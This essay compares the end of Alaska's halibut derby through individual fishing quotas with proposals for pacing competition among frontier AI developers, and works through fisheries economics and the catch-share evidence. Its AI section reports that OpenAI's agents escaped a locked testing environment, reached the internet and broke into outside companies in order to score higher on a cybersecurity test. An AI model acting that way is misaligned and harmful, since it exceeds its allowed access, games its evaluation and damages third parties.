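# What the end of fishing derbies can teach about slowing the race between AI developers

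## What was a fishing derby, and why compare it with AI development?

A fishing derby, or race to fish, is a fishery in which all boats compete for one shared catch limit, and the season closes when they reach it. Boats off Alaska fished for Pacific halibut this way until 1994. Halibut are large, long-lived bottom fish, and crews catch them on longlines, which are weighted lines with rows of baited hooks. In the last years of the derby, the fleet took its whole annual catch in a handful of openings of a day or two each. In 1995 managers gave boat owners individual shares of the catch limit, and the season again lasted most of the year.

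In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development. Their employers compete to build more capable models first, and a company that slows down alone risks falling behind. Halibut crews were once in a somewhat similar position. Most disliked the derby, but they kept racing until the rules changed.

### How the halibut season shrank

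The halibut fishery had annual catch limits decades before it had a one-day season. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018) dates the first limits to 1932, nine years after the United States and Canada signed a treaty to protect a stock depleted by heavy fishing. Managers now use the term "total allowable catch" for the most fish that boats may take from a stock in a year. A joint body, today the International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), decided how much halibut the fleet could take, while each government decided who could take it.

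In 1979, Canada capped its fleet at 435 licensed boats. The United States set no cap. By 1990 it had issued more than 6,900 halibut licenses, and 4,270 boats had landed fish (IPHC 1993). Joining cost little, since almost any vessel would do, from an open skiff to a converted crab boat. Many of the people aboard had other jobs and took leave for the opening.

As the fleet grew, the season got shorter. *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (1997) puts the season off Kodiak, in the Gulf of Alaska, at about 150 days in 1970. Pautzke and Oliver, who wrote it, were the two senior staff of the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends the rules for federal fisheries off Alaska. By Kotlarov's figures, the halibut season lasted about 125 days in 1975, about 25 in 1980, and two or three by the late 1980s. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) gives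 an average of two to three days a year from 1980 to 1994 in the areas with most of the catch. That is hard to reconcile with Kotlarov's 25 days in 1980, though the two sources may count different areas, and both show the season ending up at two or three days.

Managers shortened the season because time was the only thing they could control. With thousands of boats at sea, they could not stop each one at the right moment, so they estimated how much the fleet would catch in a given number of hours and set the length of the opening to match. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Catch as Catch Can Fish Plan* (1992), they had guessed wrong in more than half of recent openings, and the fleet had several times exceeded the limit by more than 200 percent. Every new boat and every faster way of hauling line made the next opening shorter, but a crew that held back left its fish to the others.

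### Twenty-four hours on deck

At noon on a June day in 1992, about 4,000 boats carrying some 10,000 people set off to catch halibut in the Gulf of Alaska. They had 24 hours. According to the Los Angeles Times, they set and hauled about 100,000 miles of line with 50 million hooks and landed about 27 million pounds of halibut, 60 percent of the year's limit for the area. Most of the rest was left for another one-day opening in September. Fishermen and regulators agreed that 100 good boats, or 200 at most, could have caught the Gulf's whole limit over a year.

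Crews worked through the night without sleep, hauling fish that weighed up to 300 pounds onto slick, rolling decks. By the final hours, some boats were so full that only inches of hull remained above the water. A Coast Guard pilot watching for squalls from a helicopter called those boats lucky.

The weather was good that day, with eight-foot seas and winds no higher than 30 knots. But managers set the year's dates in advance, and an opening went ahead whatever the weather. In the storms of 1991, one Coast Guard officer had logged 13 Mayday calls in an hour. Other crews ignored many of them, because stopping to help a stranger could cost a crew most of its income for the year.

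Clem Tillion, a longtime fisherman who also sat on the management council, said that in the derbies "the guys that took the most risks got lots of money" (Jiang, 2015, *Once Prone To Danger On The High Seas*). He recalled people going out sick and in boats that were not fit for the trip. Kirk Van Doren, a deckhand, told Jiang about one derby day when the fishing was good and the crew stayed out as a storm built. Two waves capsized the boat, and the crew got into a life raft and all survived.

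The rush also wasted fish. Arne Fuglvog, a fisherman from Petersburg, Alaska, recalls in PBS's *Management, Overfishing, & Alaskan Halibut* that crews set as much gear as they could and often failed to get all of it back, especially in bad weather. Abandoned hooks keep catching and killing fish on the bottom, which fishermen call ghost fishing. Pautzke and Oliver cite a Halibut Commission estimate that the fleet lost 1,860 skates of gear in 1990 and that almost two million pounds of halibut died as a result. A skate is a standard length of longline of about 1,800 feet, so the fleet left about 630 miles of line behind that year.

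Much of the fish that did reach the dock was in poor condition. The Halibut Commission's director told the Los Angeles Times about one boat that brought in 70,000 pounds, 15,000 of them already rotten. Processors received half a year's supply in a day and had to freeze nearly all of it. American crews were paid a third to a half of what Canadians got for fresh fish.

### A limit, but no shares

Overfishing was not the main problem in the halibut derby. When the council added halibut to its quota plans in 1990, Pautzke and Oliver write, the fishery was down to three or four openings a year "though the resource was in good shape."

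Kotlarov's halibut figures suggest that the stock was growing, although he says in one passage that open access exposed both halibut and sablefish, a deepwater species that many of the same crews fished, to local depletion and general overfishing. The catch per skate of gear rose from about 55 pounds in 1976 to 300 or more in the 1980s, and the estimated weight of the whole stock climbed through the 1980s and 1990s. Catch rates alone would be weak evidence because hooks also improved. Pautzke and Oliver associate the arrival of circle hooks with a doubling of each sablefish boat's fishing power. But the stock estimates and the council staff's own judgment support the same conclusion as the catch rates. The one-day openings did sometimes push the catch over the limit, which was a danger for the future, but the harm the derby was already doing to people came from the racing.

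In 1995 the United States replaced the halibut derby with individual fishing quotas. In 2005 it did the same for the Bering Sea crab derby. It also let crab quota holders join harvest cooperatives, which are groups of boats that divide a joint catch allowance by private contract.

An individual fishing quota is a right, held by one person or firm, to catch a fixed share of the total allowable catch at any time in the season. The arithmetic is simple. Each year the government works out a holder's allowance in pounds:

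allowance = (holder's quota shares ÷ all quota shares in the area) × total allowable catch

Someone with one thousandth of the shares in an area with a limit of 20 million pounds may land 20,000 pounds that year. If managers cut the limit to 15 million pounds, the same shares allow 15,000 pounds. "Catch share" is the broader term for any scheme that gives parts of the total allowable catch to individuals, cooperatives or communities.

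Under the program, the Halibut Commission still set the catch limit and, as the National Research Council notes, assessed the stock by the same process as before 1995. But a boat's catch no longer depended on how fast other boats were fishing. The 1995 season ran from March 15 to November 15 (NOAA Fisheries, *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program*, 2024), and an owner could stay in port when the forecast was bad.

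### The call to pace AI

The competitors in the AI race are frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. They all depend on compute, the computing work needed to train, test and run AI models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. A developer can use compute to answer customers' requests, do safety research or make its next model more capable, but compute used for one purpose is not available for the others.

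Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which developers produce more capable models, without stopping it. The word came into wide use with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026. More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026), and it had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*).

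The signatories asked Washington to support international work on the methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a way to slow development to be available if needed, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes this request as the starting point for its own proposals.

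The letter followed an incident that OpenAI revealed on July 21. Its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of fast development, said the company had paused its model training in response. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he told a podcast, so that society had time to prepare for what the models could do.

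Staying slower than one's rivals is harder than pausing for a while after an accident. The standard name for this difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, the term in Axios' headline. Each party gains by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. In its statement on the letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI offers help with tools for pacing "alongside other labs" and under the leadership of the US government, but does not promise to go slower alone.

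In September, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's, Amodei argues, could have done catastrophic damage. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk, if they spent the time making models behave as intended.

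The essay sets out three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the other developers.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
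3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

A company can take only the first step by itself. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a developer who slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage.

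The halibut fishery is relevant to the second step. A limit on the whole industry would restrain the total, as the halibut limit did, but developers might still race one another for the largest part of it. The comparison is clearly incomplete, because the Halibut Commission had been setting a limit in pounds for more than sixty years before anyone in Alaska received a quota, while AI has no agreed limit of any kind, whether on compute, new models or progress per year. If governments could agree on one, would giving each developer a fixed share calm this race too?

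## Why does a shared catch limit make boats race?

Whether fixed shares could slow another race depends on why the halibut crews raced. Economists had worked out much of the reason forty years before Alaska ended its derby. They first explained why a fishery that anyone may enter attracts too many boats, and later why a catch limit on its own makes their crews hurry.

### Open access attracts too many boats

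In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for a government agency. The number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, but landings had not risen for years and the fishermen earned little. Three years later, in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people called overexploitation in fisheries generally was a sign that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the income a resource brings in beyond the full cost of using it, including ordinary wages.

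A good fishing ground could earn much more than it costs to fish, but newcomers keep joining until that surplus is gone. Someone deciding whether to join looks at what the average boat earns and ignores the fish their boat would take from the others.

In Gordon's equations, the yearly catch rises with the number of boats, but each extra boat adds less because fishing thins the stock. An invented fishery with a catch curve of this kind shows what follows. Suppose that N boats together land fish worth

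$40 million × N ÷ (100 + N)

a year, and that each boat costs $100,000 a year to run. With 100 boats, the catch is worth $20 million and the boats cost $10 million, so the rent is $10 million. No other number of boats yields more. A 101st boat would add only about $99,500 to the total catch, slightly less than it costs. But its owner would land an average catch worth about $199,000, half of it fish that the other boats would otherwise have caught. So the owner joins, and others follow. At 300 boats the catch is worth $30 million, the boats cost $30 million, and the rent is gone. Three times as many boats land only half as much fish again.

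A fishery's rent, its revenue minus its costs, is largest when one more boat would add just enough to total revenue to cover its own costs. With open access, boats keep joining until the average boat only breaks even.

Two US government biologists, Gilbert and O'Malley, saw the same problem in Alaska in 1919. They wrote that a fish canner who held back achieved nothing, because "whatever he spares for spawning purposes, his competitors will thankfully accept". Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, quotes them and adds that a fishery can lose its value this way even while fish remain plentiful.

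Gordon called such fish "common property", a term that has caused some confusion. The resource economist Bishop and a co-author object that institutions based on common property have often managed resources well. A village that shares a pasture, for example, can agree on rules and keep outsiders off it. Gordon's argument applies where nobody can keep newcomers out.

### A catch limit enforced by the clock

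Halibut were plentiful in the derby years because managers protected the stock. Homans and Wilen (1997), in *A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use*, adapted the theory to such fisheries and estimated its parameters from halibut data. In their model, managers choose a yearly catch that keeps the stock at a safe size. They enforce it as the real halibut managers did, by matching the season's length to the fleet's capacity. Boats keep joining as long as a season of that length is still profitable.

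If catch rates stay constant during the opening, the arithmetic is short:

season length = total allowable catch ÷ the fleet's daily catching power

a boat's catch = total allowable catch × (the boat's daily catching power ÷ the fleet's daily catching power)

In the one-day opening of June 1992 that the Los Angeles Times described, about 4,000 boats landed an average of 6,750 pounds each. Together they took 60 percent of the area's annual limit, so at that rate they would have caught all of it in 40 hours.

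Now suppose one average crew doubles its catching power. It lands almost twice as much fish, and the 40-hour season shrinks by about 36 seconds, too little for anyone else to notice. But if all 4,000 crews do the same, the season drops to 20 hours and each boat lands exactly what it landed before, even though every crew has paid for faster gear.

A similar calculation shows why the halibut fleet grew so large. Take a limit of 20 million pounds, a price of $1 a pound, and boats that each land 5,000 pounds a day and cost $1,000 a day to run. Catching the limit takes 4,000 days of work by one boat, however many boats divide up those days. The running costs therefore come to $4 million in total, and $16 million remains to attract newcomers:

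number of boats = (value of the catch − total running costs) ÷ yearly cost of keeping one boat in the fishery

If fitting out a boat for halibut costs $10,000 a year, 1,600 boats will join and the season will last two and a half days. If it costs $100,000, 160 boats will join and the season will last 25 days. Cheaper entry means a shorter season, and the halibut fishery was cheap to enter. According to *Catch Shares in Action* (McIlwain, 2013), a case study for the Environmental Defense Fund, many boats joined part-time when crab and salmon stocks declined.

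In simulations of the North Pacific halibut fishery, good conservation made the crowding worse. The simulations are in Homans's 1993 doctoral thesis, *Modeling regulated open access resource use*, which is also where the model originated. Regulation led to more fish and larger catches, which attracted even more fishing capacity than pure open access did. In Gordon's fishery, a shrinking stock eventually discourages newcomers, but managers who keep the stock healthy remove that discouragement. Nobody ran the real fishery without rules for comparison, but the result fits the growth of the fleet and the very short seasons of the time.

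Higher prices also shorten the season. In the example with 1,600 boats, a price of $2 a pound would bring in 3,600 boats and cut the season to about 27 hours. Homans and Wilen (2000), in *Market Rent Dissipation In Regulated Open Access Fisheries*, show that growing demand for fresh fish can shorten the season so much that a market for processed fish develops. The race then lowers the value of the catch and raises the cost of landing it. In their model, much of the gain from ending the race comes from selling more of the fish fresh.

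### What ten boats would spend

Boats already in the fishery also spend money to outfish one another, on bigger engines, extra crew or faster ways of hauling line. To estimate how much, we can model the season as a contest between N equal boats for a prize V, where V is the value of the catch minus the unavoidable cost of catching it at an easy pace. Each boat's share of the catch equals its share of total spending on speed. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

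If one boat spends x on speed and the others together spend Y, its profit is

V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

The owner does best by raising x until one more dollar of spending brings in exactly one more dollar's worth of fish. Setting the derivative of the profit to zero gives that point:

V × Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1

The boats are equal, so they all spend the same amount. That makes Y equal to (N − 1)x, and x + Y equal to Nx. Putting these into the equation gives

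spending per boat = V(N − 1) ÷ N²

total spending = V(N − 1) ÷ N

For a catch worth $1 million, the results are:

| Boats | Each boat spends | All boats spend | Each boat's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $100 |

Ten boats spend 90 percent of the value of the catch on racing, and each still lands a tenth of the catch, the same share it would have landed if none had spent anything. Even two boats waste half the value. As the number of boats grows, the rent shrinks towards zero, which is Gordon's result again.

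The owners could all gain by spending less, but an agreement to do so is hard to keep. If all ten halved their spending to $45,000, each would make $55,000 instead of $10,000. But an owner who went back to spending $90,000 would land about 18 percent of the catch and make nearly $92,000.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The number of boats is fixed, and owners choose their spending at the same time, know what the catch is worth and care only about profit. The race affects neither the total catch nor the price. Catching power is proportional to spending, which is probably the least realistic assumption. If catching power rises only with the square root of spending, ten boats waste 45 percent instead of 90. Differences between boats also reduce the waste, as Karpoff notes, because the more efficient ones keep some profit. But a race that spoils the fish or floods the market also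 destroys part of V, a loss the formula leaves out.

Some theorists doubt that boats waste so much within a single season. *Within-Season Rents* compares several models of open-access fishing and concludes that in many cases the boats are more likely to maximize the season's rent than to waste it. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the lost gear and rotten fish of the halibut derby, but it is a good reason to treat the 90 percent figure as an illustration of the incentive, not an estimate for any real fleet.

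### When speed wins no extra fish

Now give each of the ten boats a fixed tenth of the catch before the season opens. A boat's profit becomes

V ÷ N − x

Spending more on speed brings in no more fish, so the best amount to spend on racing is zero. Each owner keeps the full $100,000. The owners care about money as much as they did before, and some may still buy a faster boat if it saves fuel or wages. But they no longer have to buy one just because the others did.

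A crew with a quota also loses less by waiting. In a two-day derby, a crew that spends one day in port gives up about half of its yearly catch. A crew with a quota can catch the same fish the following week, and loses only the expense of keeping the boat and crew idle for a day. Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan start from this difference in *A Safer Catch?*, their study of whether boats go out in high winds.

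All this assumes the shares are secure. If other boats can exceed their quotas without penalty, or if an owner expects the government to cancel the program next year, catching fish early is again the safest way to get them.

### Why managers could not simply limit the boats

Before they turned to quotas, managers in many fisheries tried to slow the fleet through input controls, which limit the means of fishing instead of each boat's catch. They often began by limiting the number of licenses. Owners then made their licensed boats more powerful, which economists call "capital stuffing". According to Pfeiffer and colleagues, managers responded with limits on tonnage, length, horsepower, gear, days at sea, electronics and crew size.

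Boat owners got around these rules through effort substitution, which means putting more money or labor into whatever a rule doesn't limit. An owner who may not build a longer boat can build a wider one with a bigger engine. If managers cut the number of fishing days, the owner can hire more crew and fish through the night.

Canada capped its halibut fishery at 435 boats, but the cap did not stop the race. A member of the Halibut Commission later told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the season shrank from 60 days to six within about ten years. If the catch limit stayed roughly the same, the fleet's daily catching power must have grown about tenfold, with no increase in the number of licenses. Some of that growth may have come from licensed boats that had seldom fished before, and the commissioner recalled that the number of people was rising.

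The contest model helps explain why a rule can slow a fleet down without weakening the incentive to race. Suppose a gear rule makes every boat half as effective for each dollar it spends. The season becomes twice as long, but each boat's share of the catch still depends on its share of the spending, so ten boats still waste 90 percent of the value. To reduce the waste, a rule has to make extra spending less and less useful, which it can do only if owners have no cheap substitute for what it limits.

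*Open access fisheries utilization with an endogenous regulatory structure*, which extends Homans and Wilen's model, compares three ways of holding a fishery to the same total catch and finds that they lead to different numbers of boats, season lengths and daily catches.

Limits on fishing days also set groups of fishermen against one another. According to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the Halibut Commission changed the opening date more often than any other rule, and the date was often controversial. Part-time fishermen generally wanted an early opening so they could catch halibut for as long as possible before the salmon season.

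### Reasons to hurry that survive quotas

A quota guarantees its holder a number of pounds, but some pounds are worth more than others. Fish may be easier to catch when they gather in dense schools or come close to port, and the price may be higher at certain times of the year. Costello and Deacon (2007), in *The Efficiency Gains from Fully Delineating Rights in an ITQ Fishery*, show that boats with individual quotas may still race for the best fish. (ITQ stands for individual transferable quota, one that its holder can sell.)

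In the model, a stock consists of several groups of fish, each of which is most profitable to catch on a particular date. A boat that reaches a group after the others earns less there. A firm with the sole right to a group would wait for the best date. But when a quota covers any fish in the stock, a rival can profit by arriving slightly earlier, and another by arriving earlier still. The boats keep moving to earlier dates until the better groups are no more profitable than the worst group they need to fill their quotas.

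Suppose there are three groups of fish, a million pounds each, that would earn profits of $3, $2 and $1 a pound if caught on their best dates. If the boats waited for those dates, they would make $6 million. With ordinary quotas, they catch the two better groups so early that these also yield only $1 a pound, for a total of $3 million. Costello and Deacon prove that no other equilibrium in their model does better, so the race destroys at least half of the value in this example. The size of the remaining race depends on how much the groups' best profits differ. If all three had the same best profit, boats would have no reason to race, even if the best dates differed.

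Quota holders may also waste effort by searching the same places, because each has little reason to tell the others where the fish are. Costello and Deacon model this with a number of separate places, M, that hold equal amounts of fish. A boat empties each place it visits, and the others do not know that it has been there. To empty k of the M places, the fleet needs on average about

ln(1 − k/M) ÷ ln(1 − 1/M)

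visits, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 100 places, emptying 50 takes about 69 visits, and emptying 90 takes about 229. Boats that shared what they knew would need 50 and 90. Crowding causes losses too. Boats can get in one another's way on a busy ground, and the price of quota does not make them pay for the trouble they cause.

Costello and Deacon still consider quotas unambiguously better than open access. They acknowledge that they have not shown these losses to be significant in practice. Their main model assumes identical boats, full information and no fixed cost of fishing an extra group. As remedies, they suggest separate quotas for different places or dates, or agreements among quota holders about where and when to fish.

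They do point to fisheries where the problem seems real. In the Bering Sea pollock fishery, the value of a female fish depends on its roe, which varies during the season and even with the fish's position in a migrating school. New Zealand has had quotas for paua, a kind of abalone, since 1986, but divers still tended to overfish the easiest places to reach. In 2004 a group of harvesters near Christchurch began a voluntary effort to direct diving towards less heavily fished areas.

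## Did individual quotas slow the fishing down?

In theory, a crew with a secure quota has little reason to hurry, except to compete for the best fish, as Costello and Deacon describe. Alaska's halibut crews stopped hurrying within a year. But halibut was an extreme case, and catch shares have had a smaller and less consistent effect across US fisheries as a whole.

### Halibut on both sides of the border

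Under individual quotas, Alaska's halibut season grew from two or three days a year to about eight months, and the share of the catch sold fresh more than doubled, as Knapp (1997) reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*. The season was still about eight months long in 2010, when it ran from March 6 to November 15, according to the *Pacific Halibut–Sablefish IFQ Report for Fishing Year 2010*.

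Season dates show only when boats may fish, but crews did use the extra time. In 1996 Knapp, an economist at the University of Alaska, asked quota holders by mail what the program's best effects had been. One wrote, "You can go fish—instead of a mad race!" About 38 percent of those who commented named the freedom to choose when to fish, more than named any other benefit.

The fishing grounds also became less crowded. Before quotas, regulators had banned long strings of pots in much of the sablefish fishery, partly because boats set them on top of other crews' hooks. Whales later learned to take sablefish off the hooks, and some crews wanted to use pots again. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) describes how the council gradually lifted the bans, reasoning that boats now had enough time and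 room to avoid one another.

Halibut prices rose as well. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, in *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, give yearly averages for the three years before the change and the three years after it, in 2015 dollars:

| Alaska halibut | Before quotas | After quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Landings | 41.0 million pounds | 37.5 million pounds |
| Price paid to boats | $2.17 a pound | $2.78 a pound |
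| Value of the catch | $89.0 million | $104.3 million |

The price went up by 28 percent and the value of the catch by 17 percent, although boats landed less fish. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of quotas from other changes in those years. The smaller catch, for example, may itself have raised the price.

British Columbia makes a better test because it adopted individual quotas in 1991, four years before Alaska, and its boats caught the same species. A 1995 study by Casey and colleagues, cited by Birkenbach and colleagues, found that Canadian wholesalers sold 42 percent of their halibut fresh before the change and 94 percent after it. Alaskan halibut, still caught in derbies, continued to be frozen. The price premium for Canadian halibut over Alaskan halibut grew from 15 percent to 70 percent. Grafton and colleagues later estimated that the price paid to Canadian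 boats rose by 22 to 34 percent.

Canada's advantage probably depended partly on Alaska's derby, which left Canadian boats with little competition in the fresh market for most of the year. After 1995, one Alaskan told Knapp that local crews could compete with the Canadians for that market all season. So the first fishery to stop racing may gain more than those that follow it.

The evidence on crab is thinner. The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for catch shares, reports that fewer boats caught the crab over longer seasons after the Bering Sea crab derby ended in 2005. It also reports that landings per day rose by 38 percent for king crab and 16 percent for snow crab, partly because boats spent much less time waiting in port to unload. These figures appear to be per working boat, not for the whole fleet. If so, each boat landed more crab per day even though the fleet took longer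 to catch its limit.

### Thirty-nine fisheries and their matches

Economists had long recommended catch shares based on a few striking cases such as halibut. In *Slowing the race to fish*, the Duke University economists Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith concede that critics had some reason to suspect groupthink. Their test, published in *Nature* in April 2017, covers 39 federal fisheries that adopted catch shares, including Alaskan halibut, Atlantic cod and red snapper from the Gulf of Mexico. Together the 39 fisheries were worth $402 million, according to KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017). Duke's press release, *Catch shares slow the 'race to fish'* (2017), explains that the study leaves out Alaskan crab because monthly catch data were lacking.

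The economists paired each of the 39 with a similar fishery that had no catch shares. They needed pairs whose boats could not easily move from one fishery to the other, since a boat that lost its place under the new rules might otherwise have gone to race in the comparison fishery. Distance and limits on entry made such moves difficult. They then calculated

effect = change in the catch-share fishery − change in its match

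A cold winter or a fall in demand that affected both fisheries equally would cancel out.

To measure how compressed a season was, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. Here it describes how unequally the catch is divided among the months of the year, averaged over three years before the change and three years after it. It is zero if boats land the same amount every month, and it approaches one as they land more of the year's fish in fewer months. If they land equal amounts in k months and nothing in the others, it is

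1 − k ÷ 12

The coefficient is about 0.92 for a one-month season, 0.83 for a two-month season, and 0.5 for a six-month season. Each extra month lowers it by about 0.08.

KPBS reports that boats under catch shares took an extra month, on average, to catch their fish. The 39 individual estimates, which Birkenbach and colleagues reprint in their price study, give a similar result. Their simple average is about −0.07, or a little under one month by the formula above.

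Results varied widely around the average. At the 5 percent level of statistical significance, the season became longer in 19 fisheries and shorter in seven, while the estimates for the other 13 were too uncertain to tell. Some of those 13 may have had little room to change, since earlier regulations had already lengthened the season in some fisheries.

The study counts each species, or group of similar species, as a separate fishery, as Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers economists say catch shares work* (2017) explains. As a result, 28 of the 39 belong to just two programs, one for New England groundfish and one for groundfish trawlers on the Pacific coast. Groundfish live on or near the bottom, and one boat often catches many kinds. The results look very different inside and outside these two programs:

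| | Longer season | Shorter season | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two groundfish programs (28 fisheries) | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| All other programs (11 fisheries) | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Outside the two groundfish programs, catch shares lengthened the season in every fishery. This strongly supports the theory, although the 11 fisheries come from only seven programs and so are not 11 independent tests.

Monthly data also miss the most extreme racing. A fleet that lands its whole catch on one day in June and one day in September gets the same coefficient as a fleet that fishes steadily through those two months. This probably helps explain why the estimate is only −0.14 for Alaskan halibut but −0.35 for Atlantic sea scallops. Few fisheries can have slowed more than halibut, but much of the change happened within single months.

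Red snapper fishing in the Gulf of Mexico also slowed far more than its estimate of −0.08 suggests. *Supply chains and markets for red snapper* (Asche 2020) reports that the season lengthened from about two months to the whole year as soon as catch shares began in 2007. Off the southeastern states, regulators still managed other snappers by opening and closing the season. In 2016, boats there caught nearly half the year's quota of vermilion snapper in January and July, when the two half-year seasons opened. *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes* reports that the fishery was then almost entirely closed from April to June and again from October to December.

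### Why some seasons got shorter

All seven fisheries that sped up belong to the two groundfish programs. In New England the cod season lengthened after catch shares began in 2010, but the seasons for haddock, redfish and two kinds of flounder shortened.

Individual quotas can shorten the season for a species even when nobody is racing to catch it, because a boat that catches several species has a limited number of days to fish. Suppose a crew used to catch cod and a cheaper fish together in the spring, before the season closed. With a quota for each species, the crew can spread its cod catch over the year and sell when the price is good. To keep days free for cod, it may catch the cheaper fish all at once.

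Birkenbach (2018) modeled this idea in *More Value From the Same Fish*. In the model, boats spread out their catch of a species when landing a lot of it at once would lower its price. Spreading out the catch of a valuable species can also shift the catch of a cheaper one to earlier in the season. Data from Norwegian boats that fish for several kinds of groundfish supported both predictions.

The explanation does not fit every case. The two flounders sold for more per pound than cod, although boats caught much less of them. Haddock was second only to cod in total value among New England groundfish, but its season still shortened. Pacific coast trawlers earned more from sablefish than from any other species, but their sablefish season also became slightly shorter. Birkenbach and colleagues acknowledge the problem with haddock and the flounders, and suggest that records from individual boats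 could help explain it.

Comparing fisheries before and after a rule change usually shows the net effect but not how it came about. To trace the causes, Birkenbach, Lee and Smith (2024) built a model of how individual boats behave in *Counterfactual Modeling of Multispecies Fisheries Outcomes under Market-Based Regulation*. They designed it to show how catch shares, and the rules they replace, affect which species boats target, when they fish and how much the catch is worth.

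### Did a longer season raise prices?

The Duke group first set out to study prices. If Homans and Wilen's theory is right, prices should rise with a longer season. But a crew free to choose its dates may prefer to save money, for instance by waiting until the fish gather to spawn and can be caught quickly, even if so much fish arriving at once lowers the price.

In their price study, Birkenbach and colleagues started with the same 39 fisheries but used two other methods instead of comparing each fishery with a match. For each method, they dropped the fisheries it did not suit. They made the change because fish from different places compete in the same markets, so a quota program that raised the price of one fishery's catch could also affect the price in its match.

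One method compared each fishery's price with a global index of seafood prices. Of 29 fisheries, 20 had higher prices than the index would predict and nine had lower ones. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of the 20 and five of the nine. With a stricter allowance for prices that drift from month to month, only five of the 12 higher prices remained significantly higher.

The other method compared each fishery with an artificial match, a weighted mix of other US fisheries whose earlier prices had followed a similar path. With this method, 15 prices rose and 21 fell, but 31 of the 36 changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Three of the five significant changes were falls in the price of Gulf of Mexico groupers, whose catch shares began in January 2010. Grouper prices had been rising above those of their artificial matches until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that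 April.

Even the evidence for halibut is less certain than the rise in its price alone suggests. The estimated gain for Alaskan boats is about $25 million a year by the first method and about $9 million by the second. The second figure could easily be chance, because when the economists repeated the calculation for fisheries that had not adopted catch shares at that time, more than a third diverged even more from their artificial matches.

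The best estimates of the total gain across all the fisheries are $38 million a year by the first method and $57 million by the second, each roughly a fifth of revenue. Under the stricter allowance, the range of plausible totals for the first method includes zero. Alaskan halibut and sablefish account for about 70 percent of the second total. Birkenbach and colleagues conclude that the evidence leans towards higher prices, especially in valuable fisheries, but that large gains are not typical.

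Studies from other countries also find gains that vary with the fishery. After Peru introduced quotas for anchoveta in 2009, the season roughly doubled from 50 days and the average price rose by 37 percent, according to a study by Tveterås and colleagues cited in the price study. *Economic gains from individual fishing quotas* (Liu, Pincinato and colleagues, 2024) found that quotas in Norway raised productivity, and raised prices for some of the main groundfish. *The Impact of Transferable Fishing Quotas on Cost, Price, and Season Length* (Pincinato, Asche and colleagues, 2022) argues that the fishery and its markets determine whether boats cut costs, lengthen the season or earn better prices.

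### Longer seasons under the same kind of limit

The *Nature* study measures when boats caught their fish, and a longer season need not mean a smaller catch. In the 19 fisheries where the season clearly lengthened, average yearly landings fell in 12 and rose in seven. Some examples, again from the figures that Birkenbach and colleagues give for the three years on either side of the change:

| Fishery with a longer season | Before (million pounds a year) | After (million pounds a year) | Change |
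|---|---|---|---|
| Alaskan sablefish | 33.9 | 26.8 | −21% |
| Alaskan halibut | 41.0 | 37.5 | −8% |
| Gulf of Mexico red grouper | 4.8 | 5.2 | +8% |
| Mid-Atlantic golden tilefish | 1.7 | 1.9 | +12% |
| Pacific yellowtail rockfish | 1.1 | 2.8 | +148% |

Managers still set the total allowable catch and could raise or lower it as before. Smith, Birkenbach and Kaczan describe the benefit as letting many fishermen earn more from "the same amount of fish".

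How much individual quotas slowed fishing depends on whether the catch is measured per day or per year. In the last derby years, Alaska's halibut fleet landed roughly 14 to 20 million pounds for each day the season was open. Under quotas, it landed an average of about 150,000 pounds a day over eight months, roughly a hundredth as much. The annual catch fell by only 8 percent, and the quota formula did not require that decline.

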